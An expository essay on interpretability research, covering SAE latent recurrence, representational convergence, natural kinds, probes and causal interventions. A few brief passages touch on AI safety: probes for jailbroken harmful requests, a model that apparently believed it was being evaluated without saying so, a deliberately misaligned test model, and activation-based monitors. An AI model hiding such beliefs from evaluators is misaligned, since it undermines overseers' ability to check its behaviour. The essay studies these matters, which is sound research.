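Before comparing two networks, researchers need to know how consistent their method's results are when they repeat it on one network. Suppose 35 per cent of latents match between SAEs trained on two different networks. If only 42 per cent match between two SAEs trained on the same network, most of the mismatch comes from the SAEs rather than from differences between the networks.

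*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physical equations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, even after their latents were paired as closely as possible. But when the researchers retrained the networks themselves, a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable. Someone who compared only the latents might have concluded that retraining had changed the networks completely.

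One way to reduce this difficulty is to use a single SAE for all the networks. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a method for translating the activations of different language models into one shared space. An SAE trained on translated activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 was 93.8 to 98.8 per cent as useful as SAEs trained separately on each model. It also reconstructed the translated activations of OLMo, which was not used to train it. These models evidently have a great deal in common. But the translation was also learned, so it may have helped to create the match. The individual latents shown in the paper were chosen for their high agreement, not at random.

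Earlier studies found less agreement between single neurons. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in all five. Comparing neurons has the advantage that it doesn't require training an SAE. However, if networks store features in superposition, two networks could share most of their features but spread them over different neurons. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against shared features.

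The best-known examples are the simple detectors in image networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, which have different designs, and in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual pictures of objects. This is not surprising, because edges and curves are efficient building blocks for almost any picture. It would be riskier to assume that a dog detector would also recur across networks.

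Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims about such findings. Weak universality is the claim that networks learn similar algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality is the claim that their internal representations approach a common form. The researchers consider the weak claim better supported and much of the evidence for the strong one fragile.

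### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, an ambitious version of strong universality. It holds that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their main evidence came from comparing image networks with language models. They used pictures with captions:

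1. For each picture, find the *k* other pictures whose activations are closest to it in the image network.
2. For its caption, find the *k* other captions that are closest in the language model.
3. Calculate what fraction of these neighbours belong to the same picture–caption pairs, and average over all the pictures.

The overlap grew as the networks became more capable. The expected overlap between unrelated networks is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of pairs. With ten neighbours and 1,000 pairs, that is about 1 per cent.

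Other measures compare all the distances between inputs at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance on these measures rises with the number of dimensions, so larger networks look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. This gives 144 chances for a lucky match between two 12-layer networks, and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

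To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and measured the scores the same procedure gave by chance. After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall pattern of distances largely disappeared, but the overlap between near neighbours remained. Networks seem to match more in which inputs they place close together than in how far apart they place them. For example, one network might place three pictures at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a fourth, and another might place them in the same order but at distances of 1, 3 and 30. Gröger and colleagues named this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

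*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues contrasted differ in which of these they measure, as well as in scale. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that even the overlap between neighbours falls sharply on larger test sets.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because some set stricter standards than others. In a larger test set, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture lie closer to it, so the networks have to agree about finer differences. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed roughly stable. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layer could itself remove a trend in overall distances, but at fixed layers the corrected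 scores still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard overall convergence as an open question.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as agreement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two networks agree on a limited sample if the standard is loose enough, and that networks of different sizes generally cannot agree if the standard requires identical distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

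Whatever the outcome, it will be limited evidence about features, because these measures compare how networks arrange their inputs. Two networks could pass every test without having the same features. Even with two SAEs trained on the same network, where the arrangement of the inputs is identical, more than half of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's experiment had no match.

### Natural abstractions

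The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why different minds might share concepts. Collisions between the molecules in a gas soon wipe out almost all information about where each one started, so predicting the state of the gas a little later requires only a few quantities, such as its energy and volume. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, much of the world can be summarized in this way, and a wide range of intelligent systems will end up using roughly the same summaries.

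Wentworth calls an ideal summary a "natural latent", which is different from a latent in an SAE's dictionary. It must satisfy two conditions. For example, someone might flip a biased coin 1,000 times and record the results in two batches of 500.

- *Mediation.* Once we know the summary, the parts tell us nothing more about each other. If we know the coin's bias, the first batch does not help us predict the second.
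- *Redundancy.* We can work out the summary from any one part. Either batch alone reveals the bias to within about two percentage points.

If two agents make the same predictions about the data, a summary that meets both conditions in one agent's model can be translated into the other's. Critics of the hypothesis can accept this mathematical result. The hypothesis also includes the claims that the world contains many such summaries and that they correspond to familiar human concepts.

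One difficulty is that the conditions depend on how someone divides the data into parts. If we treat each of the 1,000 throws as a separate part, no single part reveals the bias, and the redundancy condition fails. A weaker condition, that we can still determine the summary after removing any one part, would solve this problem. Another difficulty is that the conditions can require a summary much narrower than a category such as "dog". The left and right halves of a photograph of a dog share its breed, its colour and the lighting, as well as the fact that it is a dog. A summary that captured everything one half reveals about the other would have to include all of these.

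The studies of the Platonic hypothesis test this idea only indirectly. They show that networks arrange inputs in similar ways, but not that any particular feature meets Wentworth's conditions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to a similar leap in the Platonic hypothesis, which concludes from the similarity between networks that they represent a single underlying reality. A more modest reading is that they have learned a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data.

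### The birds of New Guinea

Biologists have argued over the same kind of inference. On an expedition to the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea in 1928, Ernst Mayr distinguished 137 species of bird. The local people had 136 names for them and confused only two species that look very alike. Mayr took this as evidence that species are real divisions in nature and not inventions of taxonomists, because people with no training in zoology had drawn nearly the same boundaries.

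The villagers and Mayr may have agreed because they had a lot in common. They had the same kind of eyes and ears, and both had practical reasons to tell birds apart, the villagers for hunting and Mayr for a museum. Shared perception can produce agreement even where there is no natural boundary. For example, speakers of unrelated languages often choose similar shades as the best examples of red, although the wavelengths of light vary continuously.

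Mayr's defenders can reasonably reply that shared eyesight explains why two people notice the same differences, but not why so few birds have intermediate features. The species in one valley mostly do not interbreed, and this keeps them distinct whether or not anyone is looking. This reply is strongest for birds living in one place. It is weaker for populations spread over a continent, such as giraffes, where the gaps are smaller and experts disagree.

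It also works better for species than for larger groups, because people can agree on species and still group them differently. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer reported in 1967 that the Kalam, another people of New Guinea, group bats with birds but leave out the cassowary, a large flightless bird.

Networks are in much the same position as Mayr and the villagers. They learn from photographs and text that people produced, and people chose what was worth recording. An image network and a language model may both represent cars because people photograph and write about cars. Even a very broad collection of internet data would not remove this common influence, so convergence between current networks is limited evidence about the structure of the world.

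The objection about shared human data matters less than it seems for classifying features. If a network has a feature for cars because people photograph cars, it still has that feature. The shared data casts doubt on whether the feature reflects a natural division in the world, but not on whether it reflects a division in the network. A bias shared by the researchers' tools is a more serious problem for a catalogue of features. If every SAE tends to merge two features, the merged latent will recur even in networks that never combine them.

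### Experts who disagree about real species

Poor agreement can also mislead. In a 2003 paper, Phil Culverhouse and colleagues reported on trained people identifying dinoflagellates, a group of single-celled plankton. When given the same specimens again, people repeated their own answers only 67 to 83 per cent of the time, and different people agreed with one another 43 per cent of the time. Specialists who routinely made the particular distinctions did much better, with 84 to 95 per cent accuracy.

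The 43 per cent figure does not show that the species are imaginary, because the specimens were difficult and some of the people had more relevant practice than others. An SAE trained on too little data is like an inexperienced taxonomist. If it fails to find a latent again, that may reflect its training more than the network.

The comparison is limited because biologists can check a doubtful identification with DNA or by breeding the organisms, while researchers seldom have a separate record of the right answer when a latent fails to reappear. They can improve the training and see whether agreement rises, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues. If some disagreement remains however long they train, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, insufficient training becomes a less convincing explanation.

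### Which decisions can recurrence support?

Recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for something to count as a distinct feature. A network may have memorised a celebrity's birthday and represent it in a feature so rarely active that most SAEs miss it. A latent for "female names other than Lily", on the other hand, could appear in every run because the sparsity penalty always favours merging "Lily" with "female name". A researcher who found this latent a hundred times would learn about the sparsity penalty, but not whether the network treats Lily differently.

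Matching is a special case, because claiming that two networks share a feature already means claiming that it recurs. Researchers must still decide what has to recur. Two features can have similar directions without having similar activations, as the example from Nelson and colleagues' work shows, and neither similarity ensures the same effect on the output. Researchers also need to rerun the method on one network as a control, since otherwise they cannot tell whether a failed match is due to the networks or the method.

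Recurrence is most informative about families of features. Curve detectors can appear in several networks even if the individual detectors do not match one to one, and a region of the activations can recur even if its latents do not. To treat "curve detector" as a kind with members in many networks, researchers need to find curve detectors in more than one. They do not need recurrence to show that a family exists in a single network, just as an animal found on only one island can still be a real species.

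Even for families of features, recurrence is not sufficient evidence, because a shared method or shared data could produce it. The evidence is strongest when the features also recur under a different method. Curve detectors have strong support by this standard because Olah and colleagues found them among the neurons, without an SAE, and checked them with synthetic images as well as photographs. Few of the latents in a large language model's dictionary have comparable support.

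## Do feature groups support predictions beyond the data that produced them?

A group of features is more useful if, when the members researchers have studied share some further property, the members nobody has studied probably have it too. Philosophers call such a group projectible. A group could appear in every network without being projectible, and researchers would then learn nothing from it except that it exists.

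### Sulphur, emeralds and ravens

John Stuart Mill pointed out in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the members of some groups have much more in common than the members of others. White things share little except their whiteness, whereas pieces of sulphur share a melting point, a way of burning and so many other properties that Mill thought chemists would never discover them all. Jade is a familiar group that does badly by this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is two distinct minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A jeweller who measured the density of ten pieces of jadeite and assumed that all jade had the same density would be wrong about nephrite, which is less dense.

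In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed that we cannot work out from past observations alone which groups support predictions about new cases. In a version of his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first predicts that emeralds dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue. Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green".

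Goodman argued that we can project "green" but not "grue" because people have long used "green" in predictions and have not used "grue". This makes projectibility depend partly on the history of our language, which conventionalists will welcome. W. V. Quine, in the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), tied projectibility to similarity instead, arguing that green things form a kind and grue things do not. He applied this to Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf ought to be evidence that all ravens are black. Quine answered that non-black things do not form a kind, so observing the leaf does not support a generalization about all of them.

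Quine thought that natural selection gave people a rough innate sense of similarity, and that science gradually corrects it until a mature science no longer needs the notion. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, keeps the notion but ties it to a domain. A category is a natural kind for a domain if scientists cannot successfully predict and explain things in that domain without it. This standard is stricter than usefulness, because a useful group fails if researchers can do just as well without it.

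### Which groupings of animals predict best?

Pheneticists and cladists each claimed that their groups best supported predictions about new characters. The botanist John Gilmour argued that a classification is more natural the more generalisations it supports, and Sokal and Sneath adopted this standard. They reasoned that organisms that match on many recorded characters will probably match on unrecorded ones. In the late 1970s, James Farris argued that cladistic classifications meet that standard better than phenetic ones. The tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes is also the most compact summary of the characters, and Farris expected it to predict new characters best.

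Crocodilian lungs show how such a prediction might work. Air flows in one direction through much of a bird's lung, instead of in and out as in ours. In 2010 Colleen Farmer and Kent Sanders reported one-way flow in alligators, which someone who grouped crocodilians with birds might have predicted. But Emma Schachner and colleagues later found it in a monitor lizard too. The trait may therefore be much older than the common ancestor of birds and crocodilians. If so, it isn't evidence for grouping them together.

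Many successful predictions do not favor one school over another, because the schools agree on the groups involved. For example, any sensible classification puts the Pacific and European yews together. After chemists found the cancer drug taxol in the bark of the Pacific yew, others found a closely related compound in the needles of the European yew and could make the drug from it.

The studies of congruence come closest to a general test, because checking whether larvae and adults give the same groups is much like checking whether a classification based on larvae predicts the adults. Their results were disputed, and they compared whole classifications rather than counting correct predictions. A more direct test would hide some characters, predict them from each classification and count the errors. The classification that predicts best might well depend on which characters are hidden, since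 crocodiles resemble lizards in how much food they need but birds in heart structure.

### What a fair test needs

To test a group of features fairly, researchers first define the group using one set of inputs. They then use it to predict something about different inputs, or about a property they did not use to define the group. Finally, they compare the result with the best prediction they can make without the group. This baseline corresponds to Magnus's standard, since a group that does not improve on it is not indispensable.

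The examples that suggested a label cannot also test it, because a large dictionary will contain latents that fit them by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents, each active on a random half of all texts. A researcher marks ten texts as polite or rude and looks for latents that are active on exactly the polite ones. Each latent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so about 128 will fit perfectly. On ten new texts, each of these will be right about five times. Real latents are usually active much less often, but a search through thousands of them can also turn up chance matches.

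### Testing the descriptions of latents

The most common predictive test concerns a latent's description. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain a standard version:

1. Show a language model passages on which the latent is strongly active, others on which it is less active, and some on which it is silent. Ask for a description.
2. Give the model the description and a set of unmarked passages, and ask it to estimate how active the latent is on each.
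3. Calculate the correlation between the estimated ranking and the true one.

Researchers usually average this score over all the latents in a dictionary, which can hide low scores among the most active latents. Suppose 9,900 latents each respond to one pair of words, score 0.9 and are active on one token in 100,000. Another 100 latents account for nearly all of the reconstruction, and each scores 0.1 and is active on half of all tokens. The average score is 0.89. If we weight each latent by how often it is active, the average falls to 0.10, which better reflects what a researcher would find on an ordinary page of text. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

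Even a good score is limited evidence, because Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores from networks with random weights. Joshi and colleagues add that a description that predicts when a latent is active on new text does not establish what the latent does in the network.

Descriptions of single neurons can also predict their activity well. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject.

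In one harder test, they removed a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones estimated from a description of the neuron. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. In another, the agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These passages were new, so the descriptions were useful beyond the text they were based on.

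### Latents against simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. It needs labelled examples but no dictionary, so it is a natural baseline for latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on SAE latents. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. The ordinary probes could use all of Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, while the SAE probes could use only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

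Kantamneni and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In most comparisons, they used one set of examples to choose the best method for each task and another to measure its AUC. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options to see what the SAE probes added.

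With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected latents to help more when data was poor, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful units should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the sample. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which either "yes" or "no" answers were rare, and sets with up to half the labels corrupted. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

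The researchers also tested whether probes still worked on different kinds of text. One latent responded to the phrase "living room". It had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. In the English data, "living room" and "living room in English" described the latent equally well, just as "green" and "grue" both describe the emeralds we have seen. Only "living room in English" also fit the latent's inactivity on the French phrase.

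Testing a latent on new examples from the same source may not reveal that it relies on a quirk of that source. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The latent would still work on new texts from the same collection, but there is no reason to expect it to work where AI and human texts end the same way.

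One latent did predict better than the labels used to select it. It seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the grammaticality labels in a well-known data set. Kantamneni and colleagues took the majority answer of three language models as correct and found that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, although they had also found some wrong labels using the probe.

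The choice of baseline affected several other results. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks when the SAE probes could use every token in a text and the ordinary probes could use only the last. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use every token. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared after a hard search for a better baseline.

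### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 on a single task, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on other collections of requests, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless test prompts contained harmful text but asked only for synonyms of its key words, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words.

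An ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent could separate even the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This reduced the AUC by about 0.002 on new requests of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost information that was useful mainly for the unfamiliar requests.

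The comparison understates how useful latents are for finding flaws in a dataset. Early on, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two groups responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences from the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the passages on which an ordinary probe was most active.

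After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work judged by the problems it solves.

### Predicting what a latent will do

Researchers can steer a network by adding a latent's direction to the network's activations or by suppressing the latent. Steering mainly provides evidence about causes, but it also tests the latent's label. If a latent belongs with others labelled "green", strengthening or suppressing it should affect what the network writes about green things.

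AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept. A language model grades each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades and is 0 if any grade is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat one word. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with SAE latents, and so did several methods trained on labelled examples.

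Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that much of the weak performance of steering was due to the choice of latents. The latents that best detected a concept in the input were rarely the ones that best produced it in the output. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

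Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both responded to the word "green" and seemed to make green-related words more likely, but had different effects when suppressed. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was connected mainly to later latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, so the researchers inferred that it should matter when someone asked for the code for green. Suppressing it did change that answer to the code for blue.

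To test whether this worked more generally, they collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking latents. In each set, only one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each set by how likely each was to change the answer, then scored the position of the correct latent from 0 for first to 1 for last. Random ranking would average 0.5.

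| What Opus 4.7 could see | Average position of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Passages that most activate each latent | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words each latent directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later latents each one affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the passages alone was little better than guessing. Adding information about later latents helped, but the right latent still often ranked far from the top. Ten sets are a small sample, and the researchers had chosen latents that looked alike. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that latents have the same effect because they are active on the same text, which is the usual basis for their labels.

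### Prediction without a dictionary

Researchers can also read activations without sorting them into latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions included details about users that the context implied, such as their occupation. They also helped reveal when Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

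In an automated test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given these descriptions did better than the baselines. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring them requires examining activations as well. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

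These tools do not overturn the negative results for SAEs, but they can support useful predictions without a catalogue of features. That makes it harder to argue that a catalogue must be right because it supports such predictions. The tools' descriptions still group activations under words such as "deception" or "evaluation", but nobody has to fix the list of groups in advance.

### Many groupings can predict well

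A cook who learns that courgettes are vegetables can predict that they will go better with salt than with sugar, and a botanist who learns that they are fruits can predict that they contain seeds. Both groups are projectible, as a promiscuous realist would expect, so prediction can't settle the choice between them for someone who wants a single correct classification.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made relatively little difference to how well SAE probes classified texts, although a dictionary of a million latents divides the activations much more finely than one of 16,000. If both dictionaries predict about equally well, their predictive success is no reason to prefer either division.

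For an ordinary probe, we can prove a stronger result. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations, *w · x*. If we rotate the axes of the activation space with a matrix *R*, the activations become *Rx*, and a probe with the weights *Rw* gives exactly the same answer:

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

A probe that can use every axis predicts equally well with any set of axes, so its success cannot show that one set is more natural. A probe limited to a few latents is more informative because it succeeds only if the property aligns with those latents. Even then, another dictionary may contain a different small set that predicts the property just as well.

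### What a failed prediction counts against

A failed prediction can also have several explanations. Smith and colleagues considered four for their result on harmful requests. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and people may disagree about what it includes. The network may use simple concepts that the SAE learned badly, or the SAE may have missed some of them. The SAE's dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so using a small set of latents would not make it more likely to pick out what matters.

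A prediction may fail because the SAE learned concepts badly or missed them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from features they had chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, despite accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance. Latents from such an SAE could easily fail a predictive test even though the features existed.

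Researchers may have misjudged neurons in a similar way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the last layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in the network's design, and that weak research tools made the problem worse. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If this is right, researchers correctly saw that many neurons in that network were hard to understand, but concluded too quickly that neurons were the wrong units to study.

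Blaming the tool for every failure would make claims about features impossible to test. Doing so is more convincing when another tool succeeds on the same task. The ordinary probe's success on harmful requests shows that the activations contained the information, so the SAE probes did not fail for lack of it. The network may still lack a feature for harmful intent because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a probe can predict refusals accurately when an earlier layer represents something else that affects both the activations and the refusals.

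Predictions test a label most decisively when its scope is definite. The French prompts showed that the "living room" latent does not cover living rooms in general, and that result holds whatever the choice of dictionary or philosophy. They did not show whether the network has a general feature for living rooms. A probe trained on prompts in both languages might find a single direction that the network uses for both, but it would predict equally well if it added together two unrelated directions, one for English and one for French.

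## Do causes hold a feature group together?

The designers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, split it across two graphics cards because one card did not have enough memory. After training, most of the first-layer filters on one card did not respond to colour, while most of those on the other did. The same two groups formed in every training run, although the card that ended up with the colour filters varied. This division was unplanned, and probably arose because several layers on each card received input only from that card.

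This explains where the two groups came from, but not what they do. We can ask two causal questions about any group of features:

- *Origin.* What in the training data, the objective or the network's design produced the group and kept it in place as training went on?
- *Role.* What do the members do in the trained network, and do later layers use them in the same way?

Researchers study the origins of features by changing something about the training and training the network again. Elhage and colleagues, for example, made their artificial features sparser and found that the network arranged them differently. Researchers study the roles of features by changing the activations while leaving the weights alone. These two methods can group features differently. Anthropic's two latents for the word "green" may have been learned from similar texts, but only one of them affected the model's output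 about the colour of grass.

### When are two mechanisms the same?

Boyd proposed that natural kinds are clusters of properties that a mechanism keeps together. If so, we should split a group when different mechanisms lie behind its members, and lump two groups when the same mechanism lies behind both. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) gives examples from psychiatry. If schizophrenia turned out to have two separate mechanisms, psychiatrists should recognise two disorders. If major and minor depression had the same mechanism, they should recognise one.

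Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that this rule cannot remove convention, because people's purposes affect how they count mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico divide the difficulty into three problems, and all three arise for features:

- *Boundaries.* A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so what belongs to it depends on what we want to explain. The mechanism of a curve detector might include the edge detectors that supply it, or the circle detectors that use it, or neither.
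- *Degree of abstraction.* Two mechanisms can be alike in outline and different in detail. We cannot simply ignore differences that have no effect, because any difference we can detect has some effect. Someone has to decide which effects are too small to matter.
- *No one-to-one match.* People catch HIV in different ways and develop the same disease, while syphilis can lead to quite different conditions in different patients. Doctors who classify by origin will therefore get different groups from doctors who classify by what is happening in the body. Features that arose from different data might likewise have the same role.

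In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) develops another of Craver's worries. The liver cells of two people contain separate mechanisms, so they are the same type of cell only if those mechanisms are of the same kind. If that kind is itself a cluster held together by a further mechanism, the same question arises about that mechanism. The regress would stop if we reached parts with sharp essences, such as atoms, but Slater doubts that biologists can always analyse their mechanisms into such parts.

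A neural network has a bottom level, because its whole computation consists of known arithmetic on known weights. This stops the regress but does not answer Craver's objection. No two curve detectors have exactly the same weights, so researchers who compared them at that level would never put two in the same group. They have to choose a coarser description, and the weights do not determine which one.

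### Stability and causal networks

Slater responds by dropping the requirement for a mechanism. On Slater's account, inference requires only that the properties reliably stay together, whatever the reason. A mechanism isn't sufficient for this, because it can be unreliable. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady only while it has power, so a guest who knows there is a thermostat still doesn't know that the room will stay warm. A mechanism may not be necessary either. Every up quark has the same charge and spin, perhaps simply as a matter of fundamental law.

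For features, this would make the causal test largely redundant. Researchers could check whether the typical properties of curve detectors stay together across seeds, data sets and network designs, without also looking for the cause. Onishi and Serpico object that some scientific inferences depend on knowing the underlying process, and the "green" latents support this objection. Researchers were helped in predicting these latents' different effects by their connections to later latents, not by the text that activated them.

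The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi defines a natural kind as a highly connected node in a causal network, which means that a few core properties cause many others. Gold's atomic number, for example, helps cause its density, colour and melting point. Khalidi does not require a mechanism with parts that work together. Magnus notes in *Epistemic categories and causal kinds* that such kinds can overlap. Lithium-8 belongs both with other forms of lithium and with forms of other elements that undergo the same type of radioactive decay. Kinds can also be more or less natural in several respects, such as how many properties go together and under how wide a range of conditions.

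This account suits features well. It allows a detector for left-facing dog heads to belong to two groups, and it explains why "active on more than one input in a hundred" defines a poor group, because little else follows from meeting that criterion. But Onishi and Serpico show that the account still relies on convention when we draw the causal network. Suppose a property Q₁ produces an effect whenever either Q₂ or Q₃ accompanies it. We can draw one node for "Q₁ with Q₂ or Q₃", or separate nodes for "Q₁ with Q₂" and "Q₁ with Q₃". Both drawings describe the same causes but suggest different numbers of kinds. A researcher would face this choice with a latent that affects a later layer only when one of two other latents is active.

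Onishi and Serpico conclude that no satisfactory account of natural kinds can leave out human interests. Much remains objective, however, because people choose which effect to explain and how much detail to include, but not how an experiment turns out. For example, a researcher might claim that only a certain group of features helps a language model to close brackets. The choice of brackets reflects the researcher's interests, but the claim can still be false. This fits Magnus's view that a group is a natural kind only for a domain, which here could be a single network, a single task or all image-recognition networks.

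### What each intervention shows

Researchers have four main ways of testing what a feature does:

| Intervention | What researchers do | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove the feature's contribution, or replace it with an average | The network's normal output depends on the feature | How the network uses it |
| Steering | Add to the feature's strength | The direction can push the output a certain way | Whether the network normally uses the direction like that |
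| Patching | Replace an activation with its value on another input | The activation carries a difference between the two inputs that affects the output | What else it carries |
| Interchange intervention | Patch an activation and compare the result with what a proposed algorithm predicts | The network behaves like the algorithm under that change | Whether other algorithms fit equally well |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching works in two directions. Suppose a language model continues "The keys next to the counter" with "are" and "The key next to the counter" with "is". A researcher can copy one component's activation from the "key" run into the "keys" run. If the model then outputs "is", the component was necessary for the plural answer. The researcher can also copy the activation from the "keys" run into the "key" run. If the model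 then outputs "are", the component is sufficient for the plural answer, at least when everything else is as it was in the "key" run.

Testing a group's features one at a time can be misleading. Suppose two features both detect plurals, and a later layer uses whichever is stronger. Ablating either one has no effect because the layer then uses the other, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both would show that the pair is necessary. Language models sometimes compensate this way when researchers remove a component.

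Interchange interventions belong to a framework called causal abstraction. Its advocates compare a neural network to the weather or an economy in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), because all three have a huge number of small interacting variables. The aim is to find a few larger variables that respond to interventions in the same way. A standard test case is a puzzle with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm works like this:

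1. Set B₁ to "same" or "different" for the first pair.
2. Set B₂ to "same" or "different" for the second pair.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers choose a part of its activations that might correspond to B₂. They run the network on a puzzle where both pairs match, so that it answers "yes". They then replace the chosen part with its value from a puzzle where the second pair differs. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network gives the predicted answer.

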